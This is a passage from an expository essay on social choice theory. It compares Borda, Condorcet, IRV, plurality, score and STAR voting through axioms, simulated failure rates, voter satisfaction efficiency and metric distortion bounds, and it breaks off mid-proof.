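A supporter of Borda can say that B is the better compromise, because electing B instead of A gives three voters a winner one place lower on their ballots and two voters a winner two places higher. But the two BCA voters gain two places only because C stands between B and A on their ballots. All five voters rank C below B, so C has no claim to win, yet if C withdraws, Borda elects A by three points to two.

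The mathematician Donald Saari defends Borda without relying on how strongly anyone feels. He treats a profile as a point in a space with one dimension for each possible ranking (six for three options) and splits it into parts. He argues that some of these parts are ties and should not affect the result. One kind is a reversed pair such as ABC and CBA, in which the two voters disagree about every comparison. Another is a balanced cycle such as ABC, BCA and CAB, in which each option is first once, second once and last once. Once these parts are removed, plurality, Borda and head-to-head majorities all agree.

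Plurality goes wrong in the running example because it doesn't ignore reversed pairs. Cancelling 35 ABC ballots against the 35 CBA ballots leaves 5 ABC and 25 BCA, and B wins easily under all three methods. A's lead over B in the original plurality count came entirely from the cancelled pairs, each of which gives one first place to A, one to C and none to B. Head-to-head majorities and Borda both ignore reversed pairs, so supporters of Condorcet can accept this half of the argument.

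Their disagreement with Saari is about cycles, and the five voters show why. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Add two reversed pairs, each made up of CAB and BAC. They are ties, so both sides agree that they change nothing. The profile is now 3 ABC, 2 BCA, 2 CAB and 2 BAC.
2. Remove two balanced cycles, each made up of ABC, BCA and CAB.
3. One ABC ballot and two BAC ballots remain, and B beats A by two to one.

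A led B five to four before the second step and trails B after it. The nine ballots in the first step are the ones Young used to show that Condorcet rules violate reinforcement. The five-voter example is therefore a smaller version of the same dispute, which is over whether anyone may delete a cycle.

Saari deletes cycles because head-to-head counts discard the information that each voter has a consistent ranking. The three ballots in a balanced cycle give the same head-to-head totals as three voters with inconsistent preferences, two who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and one who prefers the opposite each time. Saari sees a majority cycle as a side effect of losing this information, and A's majority over B among our five voters as partly the result of the same loss.

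Defenders of Condorcet reply that a cycle is a tie only when there are no other voters, because its three majorities then conflict and there is no fair way to choose among them. But four of the six voters that the second step removes prefer A to B. Once other voters have put C out of contention, that majority no longer conflicts with anything, and deleting these voters discards real opinions about the two options that still matter. The philosopher Mathias Risse argued that neither Saari's objections to majority rule nor his positive case for Borda succeeds, but he also thought that supporters of Condorcet have no argument that should convert a supporter of Borda.

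People who disagree about whether a Condorcet winner should always win can each describe cases that the other side finds uncomfortable. Peter Fishburn constructed one with 101 voters and nine candidates. One candidate, the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others by only 51 to 50, while a second beats each of the remaining seven by a much larger majority. Fishburn thought the second might be the more satisfactory choice. Felsenthal disagrees and would always elect the Condorcet winner.

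Elsewhere, though, Felsenthal worries that majority decisions leave a permanent minority powerless, and he lists, as one possible aim for an assembly, that every voter or sizeable group should be able to block its worst option. By that standard, B should win among the five voters, because nobody ranks B last and two people rank A last. But this is a weak reason to adopt Borda, which protects those two voters only while C is on the ballot. With four ABC voters and one BCA voter, it elects A by eight points to six. A veto protects a minority more directly. When there are more options than voters, each voter can simply strike one out, but in a larger electorate voters would have to form alliances to use the veto.

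## Estimating how often each failure happens

Several arguments in the previous section depended on how often a failure happens. For example, a Condorcet rule's violation of participation is less serious if majority cycles are rare. Researchers estimate such rates by counting profiles exactly, simulating elections, or searching the ballots of real elections. The first two methods require an assumption about which preferences voters are likely to hold, and the estimates depend heavily on it.

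### Three methods

Even with only three voters and three options, the estimated chance of a majority cycle depends on how we assume voters rank the options. Each voter has six possible rankings, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and 12 of these contain a cycle. Under the assumption theorists call *impartial culture*, each voter picks a ranking at random, independently of the others, so all 216 profiles are equally likely and the chance of a cycle is 5.6 per cent. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, we ignore who cast which ballot and treat every possible tally as equally likely. Two of the 56 tallies contain a cycle, so the chance is 3.6 per cent. If all voters rank the options by distance from their own position on a left–right scale, the chance is zero.

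Exact counting quickly becomes difficult as the number of options grows. In *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions*, Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019) counted the tallies in which some voter would do better by not voting. They described these tallies with linear conditions, such as "B beats A by at least two votes", and used a theorem from geometry that gives the number of whole-number solutions as a polynomial in the number of voters, n. For Copeland's rule with three options and an odd n, the number of such tallies is n⁴/192 − 5n²/96 + 3/64. With 13 voters, this gives 140 of 8,568 tallies, or 1.63 per cent, the highest rate for any number of voters. For maximin with four options, the count requires 55,440 different polynomials, and exact counts for five options will probably remain infeasible for years.

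Simulations can handle more options and more realistic assumptions. In a *spatial model*, voters and options are points, and each voter ranks the options from nearest to farthest. In the *Mallows model*, each voter's ranking is a noisy copy of one reference ranking. In an *urn model*, a ranking becomes more likely each time a voter draws it, so voters' rankings are more alike than under impartial culture.

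Real ballots can be studied without a model of how people vote, but in most elections voters mark only one choice, which isn't enough to check for most paradoxes. Two of the studies below use the same 315 complete-ranking profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. A failure that happens once in a thousand elections would probably not appear among these profiles.

### Sixteen million elections with three candidates

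*How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* (Plassmann and Tideman, 2013) uses a spatial model of voting. The three candidates are points in a plane, and the voters are spread around a centre in a bell-shaped distribution. The lines midway between each pair of candidates divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking, and the share of voters in a wedge gives the probability of that ranking. In earlier work, Plassmann and Tideman had fitted the model so that its tallies were distributed like those from actual elections and surveys. They then simulated a million elections at each of 16 electorate sizes and checked 14 rules for ties and nine paradoxes.

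The estimates leave out approval and score voting because the model produces only rankings, which don't determine which candidates a voter would approve or what grades she would give.

The table shows the percentage of elections with at least one tie or paradox, excluding reinforcement, which was simulated separately. The last two columns show how often each rule failed to elect the Condorcet winner.

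| Rule | Any anomaly, 10 voters | Any anomaly, 11 voters | Any anomaly, 1,001 voters | Missed Condorcet winner, 11 voters | Missed Condorcet winner, 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 29.24 | 18.81 | 4.92 | 9.87 | 4.74 |
| Borda | 25.89 | 11.96 | 2.89 | 6.17 | 2.74 |
| IRV | 25.68 | 4.90 | 0.46 | 1.47 | 0.34 |
| Black | 24.60 | 6.00 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland, Kemeny, maximin | 24.60 | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

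With an odd number of voters, the rules in the last row have an anomaly only when majorities cycle. That row therefore also gives the frequency of cycles, which is 2.79 per cent with 11 voters and 0.12 per cent with 1,001. With a million voters it is about 0.09 per cent. At that rate, 1,500 races would contain one or two cycles. That is compatible with the Australian study mentioned earlier, which found none. So at least with three candidates, pointing out that a failure happens only around a cycle is a good defence of a Condorcet rule.

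The totals favour Condorcet rules partly because of which paradoxes Plassmann and Tideman chose to count. One is failing to elect a Condorcet winner. Another is electing a candidate who would lose if one of the losing candidates dropped out. With an odd number of voters, a Condorcet rule can do this only when majority preferences form a cycle. A supporter of Borda who rejects both criteria can point out that, with 1,001 voters, each of Borda's other failures happened in fewer than one election in a thousand.

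The rates also bear on two earlier disputes. Felsenthal would reject Borda because it can pass over a candidate whom a majority ranks first. Borda did this in 2.10 per cent of elections with 11 voters but only 0.05 per cent with 1,001, and Plassmann and Tideman think the objection is much weaker at such rates. Young proved that the Condorcet criterion and reinforcement conflict, but this also has little practical effect here. Kemeny's rule violated reinforcement in at most 0.05 per cent of cases at any size tested. IRV, which that conflict does not affect, violated it in up to 0.38 per cent.

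For a small committee, having an odd number of members can matter more than the choice of rule. With ten voters, every rule in the table has an anomaly in about a quarter or more of elections, mostly because head-to-head contests are tied. A ten-member committee that uses plurality would reduce its anomaly rate by about five percentage points if it switched to Kemeny's rule, and by about ten if it added an eleventh member. If the committee can't control how many members turn up, Plassmann and Tideman recommend Black's rule, which ties in 6 per cent of elections with ten voters, compared with 21 per cent for Kemeny's.

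Impartial culture gives much higher rates than the fitted model. An earlier study that assumed impartial culture, with 25 voters, found that plurality missed a Condorcet winner in 20.9 per cent of elections and Borda in 9.2 per cent. The fitted model, with 21 voters, gives 9.2 and 5.6 per cent. Impartial culture gives every option the same expected support, so many contests are close, and a small change in the ballots or the rule is most likely to change the winner when the contest is close. Plurality does worse than Borda under both models, so the choice of model affects the rates here more than the ranking of the rules.

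### More options

Brandt and colleagues simulated a million elections for each combination of rule, model and electorate size, and recorded how often a single voter would have done better by abstaining. With four options, maximin's rate peaked at 1.0 per cent across all electorate sizes under impartial culture and 0.1 per cent under a spatial model. Copeland's rate peaked at 7.0 and 0.9 per cent. The ranking of rules by failure rate is less stable when there are many options.

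With 30 options, the rate for maximin rises to 28 per cent under impartial culture, while the rate for Black's rule stays at about 5 per cent. Maximin has the lower rate under both the spatial model (2.3 per cent, against 7.7 for Black's rule) and the Mallows model (3.0 against 9.9). A group that wanted to avoid the no-show paradox would therefore choose Black's rule under impartial culture and maximin under the other two models.

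Black's rule rarely violates participation under impartial culture because, with 30 options and random rankings, there is seldom a Condorcet winner. The rule therefore usually elects the Borda winner, and Borda never violates participation. The models that make voters more alike are probably a better guide for most groups, but they differ from one another, and nobody has fitted them to elections with 30 options as Plassmann and Tideman did for three.

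Random preferences do not always give an upper limit on failure rates. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) studied rules that elect a committee from up to seven candidates and measured how often the chosen committee violated each of 13 axioms. Most rules had higher violation rates when preferences were highly structured, for example when all voters ranked one class of candidates above the rest. Many of the axioms apply only when enough voters agree, such as the requirement to elect anyone whom a majority ranks first. Random ballots seldom produce such agreement, so rules have fewer chances to violate these axioms. The no-show paradox, by contrast, requires a close result, which random ballots often produce.

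### Letting an adversary choose the preferences

Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms*, avoids relying on one model of preferences. An imaginary adversary first gives each voter a probability distribution over rankings, chosen from a fixed set, and may coordinate these choices across voters in any way. Each voter then draws a ballot from her distribution, independently of the others. The *smoothed satisfaction* of an axiom is the lowest probability of satisfying it that the adversary can force:

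smoothed satisfaction = minimum, over the adversary's choices, of Pr(the rule satisfies the axiom on the resulting profile)

Suppose the adversary picks the three ballot types of the running example in the same proportions, but each voter has a 10 per cent chance of casting a random ballot instead. On average, A then gets 39 per cent of the first places, C gets 35 and B gets 26, while B still beats A by 59 to 41 and C by about 64 to 36. In a large electorate the shares stay close to these averages, so plurality elects A and IRV elects C almost every time. The chance that either rule elects B shrinks exponentially as voters are added.

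A participation failure, by contrast, requires some count to be almost tied, because otherwise a single ballot changes nothing. The adversary can aim for a tie, but the noise spreads the margin over a range of roughly √n votes, so the exact margin that one voter could exploit occurs with probability roughly 1/√n. Xia proves that, for a wide range of rules, this is the highest probability the adversary can achieve, and concludes that the Condorcet criterion is a bigger concern than participation under realistic models.

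The adversary's success shows that voters could hold preferences that make plurality or IRV fail in large elections, but not that they often do. In the fitted model, IRV missed a Condorcet winner in only 0.31 per cent of elections with a million voters, although such a failure may still occur in an election people care about, as in Burlington.

The other limit is that Xia counts a participation failure only if one voter could gain by staying home alone. The running example would not count, because 16 ABC voters have to stay home before IRV's winner changes. When Plassmann and Tideman allowed any number of voters to act, IRV's no-show rate with 101 voters rose from 0.12 to 0.47 per cent, and its rate of monotonicity failures rose from 0.14 to 0.86 per cent. They could not check groups in larger electorates because the computation takes too long.

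### When a low rate is misleading

One voter rarely changes the result of a large election, so failures caused by a single voter will be rare there, however badly the rule treats her ballot. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) proposes two corrections for this. Positive involvement is the condition from the first section that extra voters who rank a winner first should never make it lose. Borda, IRV and maximin satisfy it, while Copeland, Kemeny and Baldwin do not.

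Their first correction is to count only elections in which the two rules being compared choose different winners, since the choice of rule doesn't affect the others. The second is to divide the violation rate by the chance that a single voter makes any candidate lose. Suppose one extra voter causes some would-be winner to lose in 1 election in 1,000, and causes her own favourite to lose in 1 in 10,000. The violation rate is only 0.01 per cent, but her favourite is the one who loses in a tenth of the elections where her ballot makes a candidate lose.

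In the simulations, violation rates were much higher among elections where the rules disagreed than among all elections. The second measure was also surprisingly high for several rules, including Copeland and Baldwin, and increased with the number of candidates. The urn and Mallows models gave similar results to impartial culture.

Holliday and Pacuit admit that, for large elections, a defender of such a rule can reply that a vote that almost certainly changes nothing will almost certainly do no harm. But the same reply would excuse a rule for violating monotonicity or strategyproofness, at least where only one voter is involved. It is also much weaker in a committee or club, where one vote often matters. They add that some people object to a violation because it suggests that the rule picks winners on a mistaken principle. A low rate of violations won't reassure those people.

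### Combining rates with severity

A group that accepts some failures needs a way to compare a rare, serious failure with a common, mild one. The simplest formula multiplies the rate of each failure by a weight for its severity and adds the results:

expected harm of a rule = Σ (weight of axiom) × (rate at which the rule violates the axiom)

Xia reports how several rules would have performed on the 315 PrefLib profiles. Borda missed the Condorcet winner in 7.6 per cent of the profiles, or about 24, and never violated participation. Black's rule always elected the Condorcet winner when there was one, but violated participation in 0.6 per cent of the profiles, or about two. If missing a Condorcet winner has weight *c* and a participation failure has weight *p*, Borda's total is about 24*c* and Black's is about 2*p*, so Borda is preferable only if *p* is more than about 12 times *c*.

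That is a lot of weight to give a participation failure, but the ratio is unreliable because it rests on only two profiles. The threshold would be 24 with one such profile and 8 with three. Even if the 315 profiles were a random sample of elections, which they are not, a count of two would be consistent with a true average from about 0.2 to 7, so the threshold could be as low as 3 or as high as 100.

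Restricting the comparison to elections where the rules disagree, as Holliday and Pacuit suggest, makes Black's failures look more frequent. Apart from ties, Black's rule and Borda choose different winners only when Borda misses a Condorcet winner, which happened in about 24 profiles. Black's two failures are about 8 per cent of those profiles, but only 0.6 per cent of all profiles. The threshold of 12 doesn't change, because the formula divides both rules' counts by the same number.

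In the same data, maximin violated neither axiom on any of the 315 profiles, so its total is zero whatever the weights. That makes it a better choice than Borda or Black for anyone who cares only about these two axioms. Comparing Borda with Black is worthwhile only if the group has another reason to reject maximin, such as its vulnerability to clones.

Plurality missed the Condorcet winner in only 3.2 per cent of these profiles, less than half as often as Borda, although Borda does better in the fitted three-candidate model. These findings may not conflict, because the model covers only three candidates. But the choice of rates would change how the formula ranks plurality and Borda, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several sets of rates and see whether the preferred rule changes.

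The formula also gives every violation of an axiom the same weight. In one of the 24 profiles where Borda missed a Condorcet winner, she might have beaten the Borda winner by a single vote, and in another by a landslide. Felsenthal argues that some failures disqualify a rule however rarely they occur, which no finite weight can represent. A group that agrees has to remove those rules first and apply the formula to the rest. Any group should use rates for its own number of voters, because the chance that one voter causes a failure shrinks as the electorate grows, while the chance of missing a Condorcet winner levels off. Xia shows that under impartial culture, in a large enough electorate, the Condorcet rules studied therefore beat plurality, Borda and IRV for any fixed positive weights on the two axioms. Even a low failure rate can lead to several failures over time if the group votes often.

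Adding the failures separately also counts some events twice, because axioms overlap. When Borda passes over a majority's first choice, for example, it also misses a Condorcet winner. The total also doesn't reflect whether failures occur together. Suppose one rule violates two axioms on the same 5 per cent of profiles, while another violates each on a different 5 per cent. With equal weights both rules get the same total, but the first satisfies both axioms on 95 per cent of profiles and the second on only 90 per cent.

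Bardier (2025), in *The probability of satisfying axioms*, deals with this by having the decision maker put a value on each combination of axioms, while researchers estimate how often each rule satisfies each combination. Two axioms may be worth more together than separately, or one may add little once a rule satisfies the other. The drawback is that the decision maker would have to value all 127 combinations of the seven axioms in the first section's table.

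## Scoring rules by voter satisfaction in simulated elections

A group can avoid putting a value on every axiom by measuring how good the winners are. The utilitarian test does this by giving each voter a *utility* for each option, meaning a number for how satisfied she would be if it won. The best option is the one with the highest total. Real ballots don't reveal utilities, so researchers simulate voters whose utilities they already know:

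1. Draw a utility for every voter and every option from some model of opinion.
2. Turn each voter's utilities into a ballot.
3. Run each rule on the ballots.
4. Subtract the total utility of the rule's winner from that of the best option. The difference is the regret.
5. Repeat this for thousands or millions of elections and take the average.

The result is the rule's *Bayesian regret*:

Bayesian regret = average over elections of (best option's total utility − winner's total utility)

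Its size depends on the units of utility, so many researchers convert it to *voter satisfaction efficiency* (VSE):

VSE = 1 − (regret of the rule) ÷ (regret of picking a winner at random)

A rule that always finds the best option has a voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) of 1, and a random choice has a VSE of 0. A rule that does worse than chance has a negative VSE.

To apply the test to the running example, we have to add information that the rankings don't contain. We place A at 0 on a line, B at 0.55 and C at 1, and each voter at her favourite. The BCA voters are slightly closer to C than to A, which matches their ballots. If utility falls linearly with distance, the best option has the smallest total distance from the voters.

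| Winner | Rules that elect it | Total distance | Regret per voter | VSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plurality | 48.75 | 0.11 | −0.35 |
| B | Borda, Copeland, maximin, Kemeny | 37.75 | 0 | 1 |
| C | IRV | 51.25 | 0.135 | −0.65 |

A winner drawn at random would have a regret of about 0.082 per voter, so plurality and IRV both do worse than random choice here. But a single election is weak evidence about a rule. Moving B to 0.65 would change no ballots, but it would give C a smaller total distance than A. Real studies therefore average the regrets over many elections before dividing.

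### Results for sincere ballots

The early studies compared only a few rules. In the 1970s Robert Weber drew every utility independently from a uniform distribution, and Samuel Merrill (1984) used both this method and a spatial model. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) reports that both found Borda and approval voting did relatively well and plurality relatively badly. The open-source library *Election Simulator 3000* reproduces Weber's calculations. Plurality's score falls from about 75 per cent with three candidates to 70 with four, while Borda's rises from about 87 to 89. With two candidates, both rules amount to majority rule and score only about 81, because a majority that cares little can outvote a minority that cares a lot.

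Warren Smith ran a much larger study in 1999–2000, covering about 30 rules. *Bayesian Regret for dummies* explains that he varied the number of voters and candidates, the source of the utilities, and the voters' strategy and ignorance. He simulated ignorance by adding random errors to the utilities voters acted on, but measured regret with the true utilities. Score voting, which Smith calls range voting, came first or tied for first in all 720 combinations of settings.

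Jameson Quinn, a statistician, thought that impartial culture produces too many near-ties and that ordinary spatial models produce too few majority cycles. In his simulations for the Center for Election Science, voters form separate clusters on each group of related issues, so two voters may share a cluster on social questions but not on foreign policy.

Green-Armytage and colleagues instead took utilities from 610 German surveys, conducted between 1977 and 2008, in which respondents rated politicians on a numerical scale. They treated every set of three politicians in a survey as an election, which gave 126,637 elections. They measured efficiency as the percentage of elections in which a rule elects the candidate with the highest total utility, so their scores are not directly comparable with VSE.

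The table shows results from these three projects. The first two columns show results from two of Smith's 720 settings, and Shentrup's *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index* converts them from regret to VSE. The third column gives figures from the Center for Election Science. Its plurality figure is approximate, its approval range also covers most levels of strategic voting, and its Condorcet and score figures are the highest reported.

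| Rule | VSE, random utilities (%) | VSE, two issues (%) | VSE, clustered voters (%) | Best candidate elected, German surveys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 68 | 62 | 75 | 90.27 |
| IRV | 78 | 76 | 92 | 94.45 |
| Condorcet rule | 85 | 85 | 98 | 95.19 |
| Approval | 86 | 84 | 89–95 | 95.37 |
| Borda | 91 | 90 | not given | 95.42 |
| Score | 97 | 95 | 96 | 95.50 |

Different studies use different Condorcet rules. The survey figure is for maximin, and the score-voting figure beside it assumes that every voter uses the whole scale.

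### Which rankings survive a change of model

Plurality comes last in every column. Using a spatial model fitted to real elections, Tideman and Plassmann (2014) also put it among the worst three of 14 rules in *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the “best” candidate?* IRV trails the Condorcet rules in every column. Mathematica's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* likewise found a consistent gap between Condorcet rules and the rest, and minimal differences among the Condorcet rules.

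The order of the other rules is much less stable. Score voting is far ahead of the Condorcet rule in Smith's two settings but slightly behind it in Quinn's clustered model. Approval and the Condorcet rule swap places between Smith's two columns. *Why range voting is "uniquely best" among all common proposals* warns that Borda's second place is not typical, because it ranks much lower in many of Smith's other settings. In the German surveys, Borda, approval, score voting and maximin are within a third of a percentage point of one another. Such small gaps are weak evidence that one rule is better, since the elections reuse the same respondents and politicians many times.

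Whether Borda or Condorcet rules satisfy voters more depends on how the simulation models opinions. *The Best Rank-Order Voting System versus Range Voting* (Smith, 2008) identified Borda as the best ranked rule for three candidates when utilities are random draws from normal distributions. Green-Armytage and colleagues tested six sources of utilities, and in five of them a scoring rule had the highest efficiency of any ranked rule, though it tied for first in one of the five. But when they placed voters and candidates on a single line, every Condorcet rule beat every scoring rule. If utilities are independent, a higher place on a ballot is evidence of a higher utility whoever the rivals are, but on a line, a candidate's place also depends on where the rivals stand.

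Green-Armytage and colleagues consider the one-dimensional model unrealistic for candidates, because it implies that only two candidates can be anyone's last choice. They accept it for options that lie on a line, such as how much to spend on a project. So a committee that mostly votes on amounts has a reason to prefer a Condorcet rule to Borda, even if most simulated elections between politicians slightly favour Borda or a similar rule.

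Some of these authors campaign for a rule. Smith co-founded the Center for Range Voting, and Shentrup argues that range voting is objectively the best of the rules he lists. Sara Wolk directs the Equal Vote Coalition, which promotes STAR voting. Under STAR, voters grade candidates from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals enter a runoff in which each ballot counts for whichever finalist it grades higher. *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023) reports that STAR and a Condorcet rule have the highest VSE, and that the results stay broadly similar with three to twelve candidates and under several models of opinion.

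Quinn ran his first simulations before he supported STAR, and he had hoped they would favour a different family of rules. But STAR's designers used early VSE simulations to confirm their choice of a 0–5 scale, so STAR's high VSE is not fully independent evidence for it. Tideman and Plassmann's study and the German surveys also count against plurality, so the case against it doesn't depend on the campaigners.

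### Mapping where a rule goes wrong

Unlike an average, the diagrams that Ka-Ping Yee published in 2006 show which elections a rule gets wrong. He placed the candidates at fixed points on a plane whose axes represent two issues. For each spot on the plane, he simulated an electorate with a bell-shaped spread of opinion centred there, ran the election, and coloured the spot to match the winner. If a rule always elected the candidate nearest the centre of opinion, the plane would divide into regions with straight borders. In the diagrams that Wolk and colleagues show, Condorcet rules and STAR come closer to this pattern than the other rules.

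In these diagrams, IRV can give a candidate who stands between two others too small a region or none at all, which reformers call a *centre squeeze*. IRV's regions can also have strange shapes, and one section of Yee's page, which Electowiki reproduces, is titled "Nonmonotonicity City".

*Comparing Voting Systems for a Normal Distribution of Voters* (Rumpf, 2017) gives a one-dimensional version, and we can work out a similar one for the line in the running example. We keep the three options where they are but spread the voters in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.65. The table shows the IRV results as the centre of the curve moves towards B, which is at 0.55.

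| Centre of opinion | First places for A, B, C (%) | Eliminated first | IRV winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 48.5, 28.3, 23.2 | C | B |
| 0.55 | 33.6, 29.9, 36.5 | B | C |

B wins when the average voter is somewhat to its left and loses when the average voter agrees with it exactly. As opinion moves right, C gains first-place votes faster than B and overtakes it. This resembles a monotonicity violation but isn't quite one, because some voters move from B to C. B is the Condorcet winner in both rows.

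When voters' opinions have a standard deviation of 0.5, IRV elects B whenever B is the Condorcet winner, but when the standard deviation is 1, B never wins under IRV, wherever opinion is centred. These diagrams are therefore useful for explaining a failure but a poor guide to how often it happens, which depends on how widely voters and candidates are spread.

Quinn's simulations give a rough idea of how often centre squeezes occur. In almost half of his elections, the Condorcet winner also had the most first-place votes, so any reasonable rule should have elected it. Only about 9 per cent were centre squeezes like the running example, which helps explain how IRV can have a VSE of 92 per cent and still fail badly in some elections.

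### Axioms or averages

Smith contends that Bayesian regret is the only correct measure of a voting rule. Different rules satisfy different axioms, and listing them doesn't show which rule is better overall, whereas regret puts every rule on a single scale. Wolk and colleagues argue more modestly that we should ask how often a failure happens and how much damage it does. Regret takes both into account, unlike the weighted sum in the previous section, because it hardly rises when the winner is almost as good as the best option.

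But regret can measure damage only if voters' utilities can be compared. *Why we can't use humans to measure Bayesian Regret of election methods*, on Smith's own website, concedes that there is no agreed unit for this. If each unit of distance in the running example matters more than one and a half times as much to the 40 ABC voters as to everyone else, A is the best option, and plurality is the only rule in the first table that elects it.

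Green-Armytage and colleagues reply that they are evaluating rules, not actual results, so they can generate the utilities. They reason that a rule that often finds the best candidate in simulations is also more likely to do so in real elections. That seems reasonable where strength of feeling has little to do with which side people are on, but the argument is weaker for a group in which the same minority regularly has more at stake.

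People who agree on the utilities may still disagree about who should win. Shentrup imagines three brothers who can afford one piece of fruit. Two slightly prefer a banana to an orange, with utilities of 8 to 7 and 10 to 9, but the third rates the orange 11 and the banana 0. The orange has the higher total, 27 to 18, although a majority prefers the banana. Shentrup takes this as a reason to give up majority rule, but a supporter of majority rule could instead stop judging winners by total utility. More simulations wouldn't settle the disagreement, because each one already assumes that the highest total is best.

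Another problem is that the results for approval and score voting depend heavily on how simulated voters fill in their ballots. In one of Quinn's simulations for the Center for Election Science, sincere voters approve every candidate with above-average utility. On the line in the running example, the CBA voters would then approve both B and C, everyone else would approve only their favourite, and B would win with 60 approvals. Wolk and colleagues, who include Quinn, use a higher threshold, 40 per cent of the way from the average candidate's utility to the favourite's. With that threshold, all voters approve only their favourite, A wins with 40 approvals, and approval voting's VSE in this election falls from 1 to −0.35.

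Supporters of approval voting have disagreed about these simulations. Quinn posted a chart of five rules in *Simplified VSE graph* (2017). Shentrup objected that approval voting did far worse with honest voters than with strategic ones, and wrote that something seemed "drastically off" in the model. Quinn later reported that his results improved very slightly when up to 70 per cent of voters approved only one candidate.

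Score voting's results depend on how voters use the scale. In the German surveys, score voting elects the best candidate 100 per cent of the time if voters report their utilities on a common scale, because the rule and the test then add up the same numbers. If each voter instead stretches her grades to use the whole scale, the figure falls to 95.50 per cent and score voting loses almost all of its advantage. Ranked ballots leave less room for interpretation, but simulations usually still assume that voters know their full ranking and write all of it down. *A Satisficing Voter Model*, a personal project, drops both assumptions.

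VSE also leaves out anything that doesn't affect who wins. The Center for Election Science gives as examples a rule's complexity and its effects on campaigns and on who decides to run. VSE also ignores how a rule treats voters. The regret from C's victory under IRV would be the same if the 16 ABC voters had not caused it by turning out. Anyone who objects to votes that backfire, as the German judges did, still needs an axiom such as participation, and can use regret to compare the rules that satisfy it.

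## Scoring rules by their worst possible outcome

The averages in the previous section depend on how researchers place the simulated voters and options. *Metric distortion*, which computer scientists have studied since 2015, avoids that choice by measuring how bad the winner is in the worst arrangement of voters and options that could have produced the ballots.

Voters rank options by distance, as in a spatial model, but the space need not be a line or a plane. Distances only have to be the same in both directions and obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The cost of an option is its total distance from the voters, and the best option has the lowest cost. A voting rule has only the rankings to work with, so it can't calculate costs. Its distortion is:

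distortion = largest possible value of (cost of the rule's winner ÷ cost of the best option)

The maximum is taken over all profiles and all distances that fit them. A rule that always selected the best option would have a distortion of 1.

### What a head-to-head count guarantees

A single head-to-head result limits how bad an option can be. Suppose a share p of the n voters prefers X to Y, and the distance between X and Y is D.

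1. A voter who prefers X is at least D/2 from Y, because she is no farther from X than from Y and her two distances add up to at least D. The cost of Y is therefore at least p × n × D/2.
2. Voters who prefer X add no more to the cost of X than to the cost of Y. Each of the others adds at most D more. So cost(X) ≤ cost(Y) + (1 − p) × n × D.
3. By step 1, n × D is at most (2/p) × cost(Y). Substituting this into step 2 gives cost(X) ≤ (2/p − 1) × cost(Y).

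In the running example, 60 per cent of voters prefer B to A, so the voters' total distance from B is at most 2/0.6 − 1 = 2.33 times their total distance from A. The ratio reaches this limit if B and C are at the same point, one unit from A, with the 40 ABC voters at A and the other 60 voters halfway between the two points. Those 60 are equally far from all three options, and the model lets voters rank equidistant options in any order. The total distance is then 30 for A and 70 for B.

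Only 40 per cent prefer A to B, so A's total distance from the voters can be up to 4 times B's. The ratio reaches 4 if the 60 voters who prefer B are at B, again with C beside it, and the other 40 are midway between A and B, which gives total distances of 80 for A and 20 for B. The same ballots are therefore consistent with either A or B being the best option.

The bound allows C a ratio of 4.71, because only 35 voters prefer C to B, but no arrangement that fits all three rankings goes above 2.73. The worst arrangement puts A, B and C at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, the BCA voters at B, and the other two groups halfway between B and their favourites. The worst ratios on these ballots are thus 2.33 for B, 2.73 for IRV's winner C and 4 for plurality's winner A.

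### Why no rule can promise less than 3

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the limit with two options, X and Y, one unit apart, and n voters split evenly between them. Suppose the rule picks X. The voters who prefer Y may be exactly at Y, while those who prefer X are midway between the two options. The voters' distances to Y then add up to n/4, and their distances to X add up to n/2 + n/4 = 3n/4, three times as much. If the rule picks Y, the mirror image of this arrangement gives the same ratio. So every rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance has a distortion of at least 3.

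A Condorcet winner never exceeds this limit, because at least half the voters prefer it to any rival and 2/0.5 − 1 = 3. A Condorcet rule can therefore do worse than 3 only when no Condorcet winner exists. Such cases were rare in large elections in the fitted three-candidate model, so the differences between Condorcet rules described below would seldom matter there.

### From plurality to Plurality Veto

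With m options, a plurality winner has at least 1/m of the first places, so p is at least 1/m and the bound gives 2m − 1, which is 5 with three options and 19 with ten. Borda has the same bound. A voter who prefers the Borda winner to Y gives the winner at most m − 1 more points than Y, and a voter who prefers Y gives Y at least one more point than the winner. The winner can therefore match Y's total only if at least 1/m of the voters prefer it to Y. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) lists 2m − 1 as the distortion of both rules.

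IRV's distortion also grows, but far more slowly. Anshelevich and colleagues report that its order of growth is between √log m and log m. If voters and options are all on one line, it never exceeds 15, according to *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (2021), whereas plurality's still grows in proportion to m.

Copeland's distortion is 5 however many options there are. If Y beats the Copeland winner X, then X must beat some Z that beats Y, since otherwise Y would have more wins than X. Applying the limit of 3 twice, from X to Z and from Z to Y, gives a limit of 9, and a more careful argument reduces this to 5. Ranked pairs, another Condorcet rule, accepts head-to-head majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. The researchers who proved Copeland's limit conjectured that ranked pairs would reach 3, but its distortion grows as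 the square root of the number of options.

Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, finally reached 3 with a rule called Plurality Matching. It elects an option a if we can give every voter a partner, using each voter as a partner exactly once, such that everyone likes a at least as much as her partner's favourite. A voter may be her own partner. The hard part was to prove that such an option always exists. The bound then takes three steps, with b as the best option:

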